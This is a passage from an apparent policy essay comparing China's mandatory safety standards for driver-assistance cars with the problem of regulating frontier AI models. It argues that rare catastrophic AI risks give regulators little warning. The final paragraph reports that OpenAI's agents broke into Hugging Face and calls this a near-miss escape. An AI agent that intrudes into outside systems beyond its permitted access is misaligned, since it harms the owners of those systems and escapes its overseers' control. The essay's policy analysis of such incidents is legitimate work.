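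The boom in driver assistance continued despite the restrictions. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the share of new passenger cars with the technology had reached 70 per cent in 2026. The restrictions also did not prevent every death. In October 2025 a Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down lorry and killed a family of three. The driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds.

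MIIT's standard for more automated cars comes closest to what a frontier model would need. It requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and requires carmakers to test it in simulations, on closed tracks and on roads. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the 2024 version was only recommended. Carmakers, including Xiaomi, helped draft the mandatory version. So Beijing can turn voluntary AI guidance into a binding test while promoting the same industry.

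Regulators find it harder to act on a danger that has not yet killed anyone. Suppose faulty cars kill 1,000 people a year in hundreds of crashes, while an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The crashes give officials regular evidence of the danger, but there is about a 99 per cent chance that the model kills nobody in its first ten years (0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.99). A regulator that waits for deaths before acting would therefore restrict the cars but not the model.

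Cars are also easier to deal with after an accident. Investigators can recover data from the wreck and engineers can repair other cars with the same fault, but nobody can recall published model weights. An American carmaker also gains little strategic advantage if Xiaomi has to delay a parking feature.

Near misses could warn officials without anyone dying. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and two months later TC260 described a very similar case in its guidance, but no Chinese agency is known to have ordered a developer to hold back a model because of the break-in. The agents were American and nobody died, so a comparable escape by a Chinese model would better show how Beijing responds.
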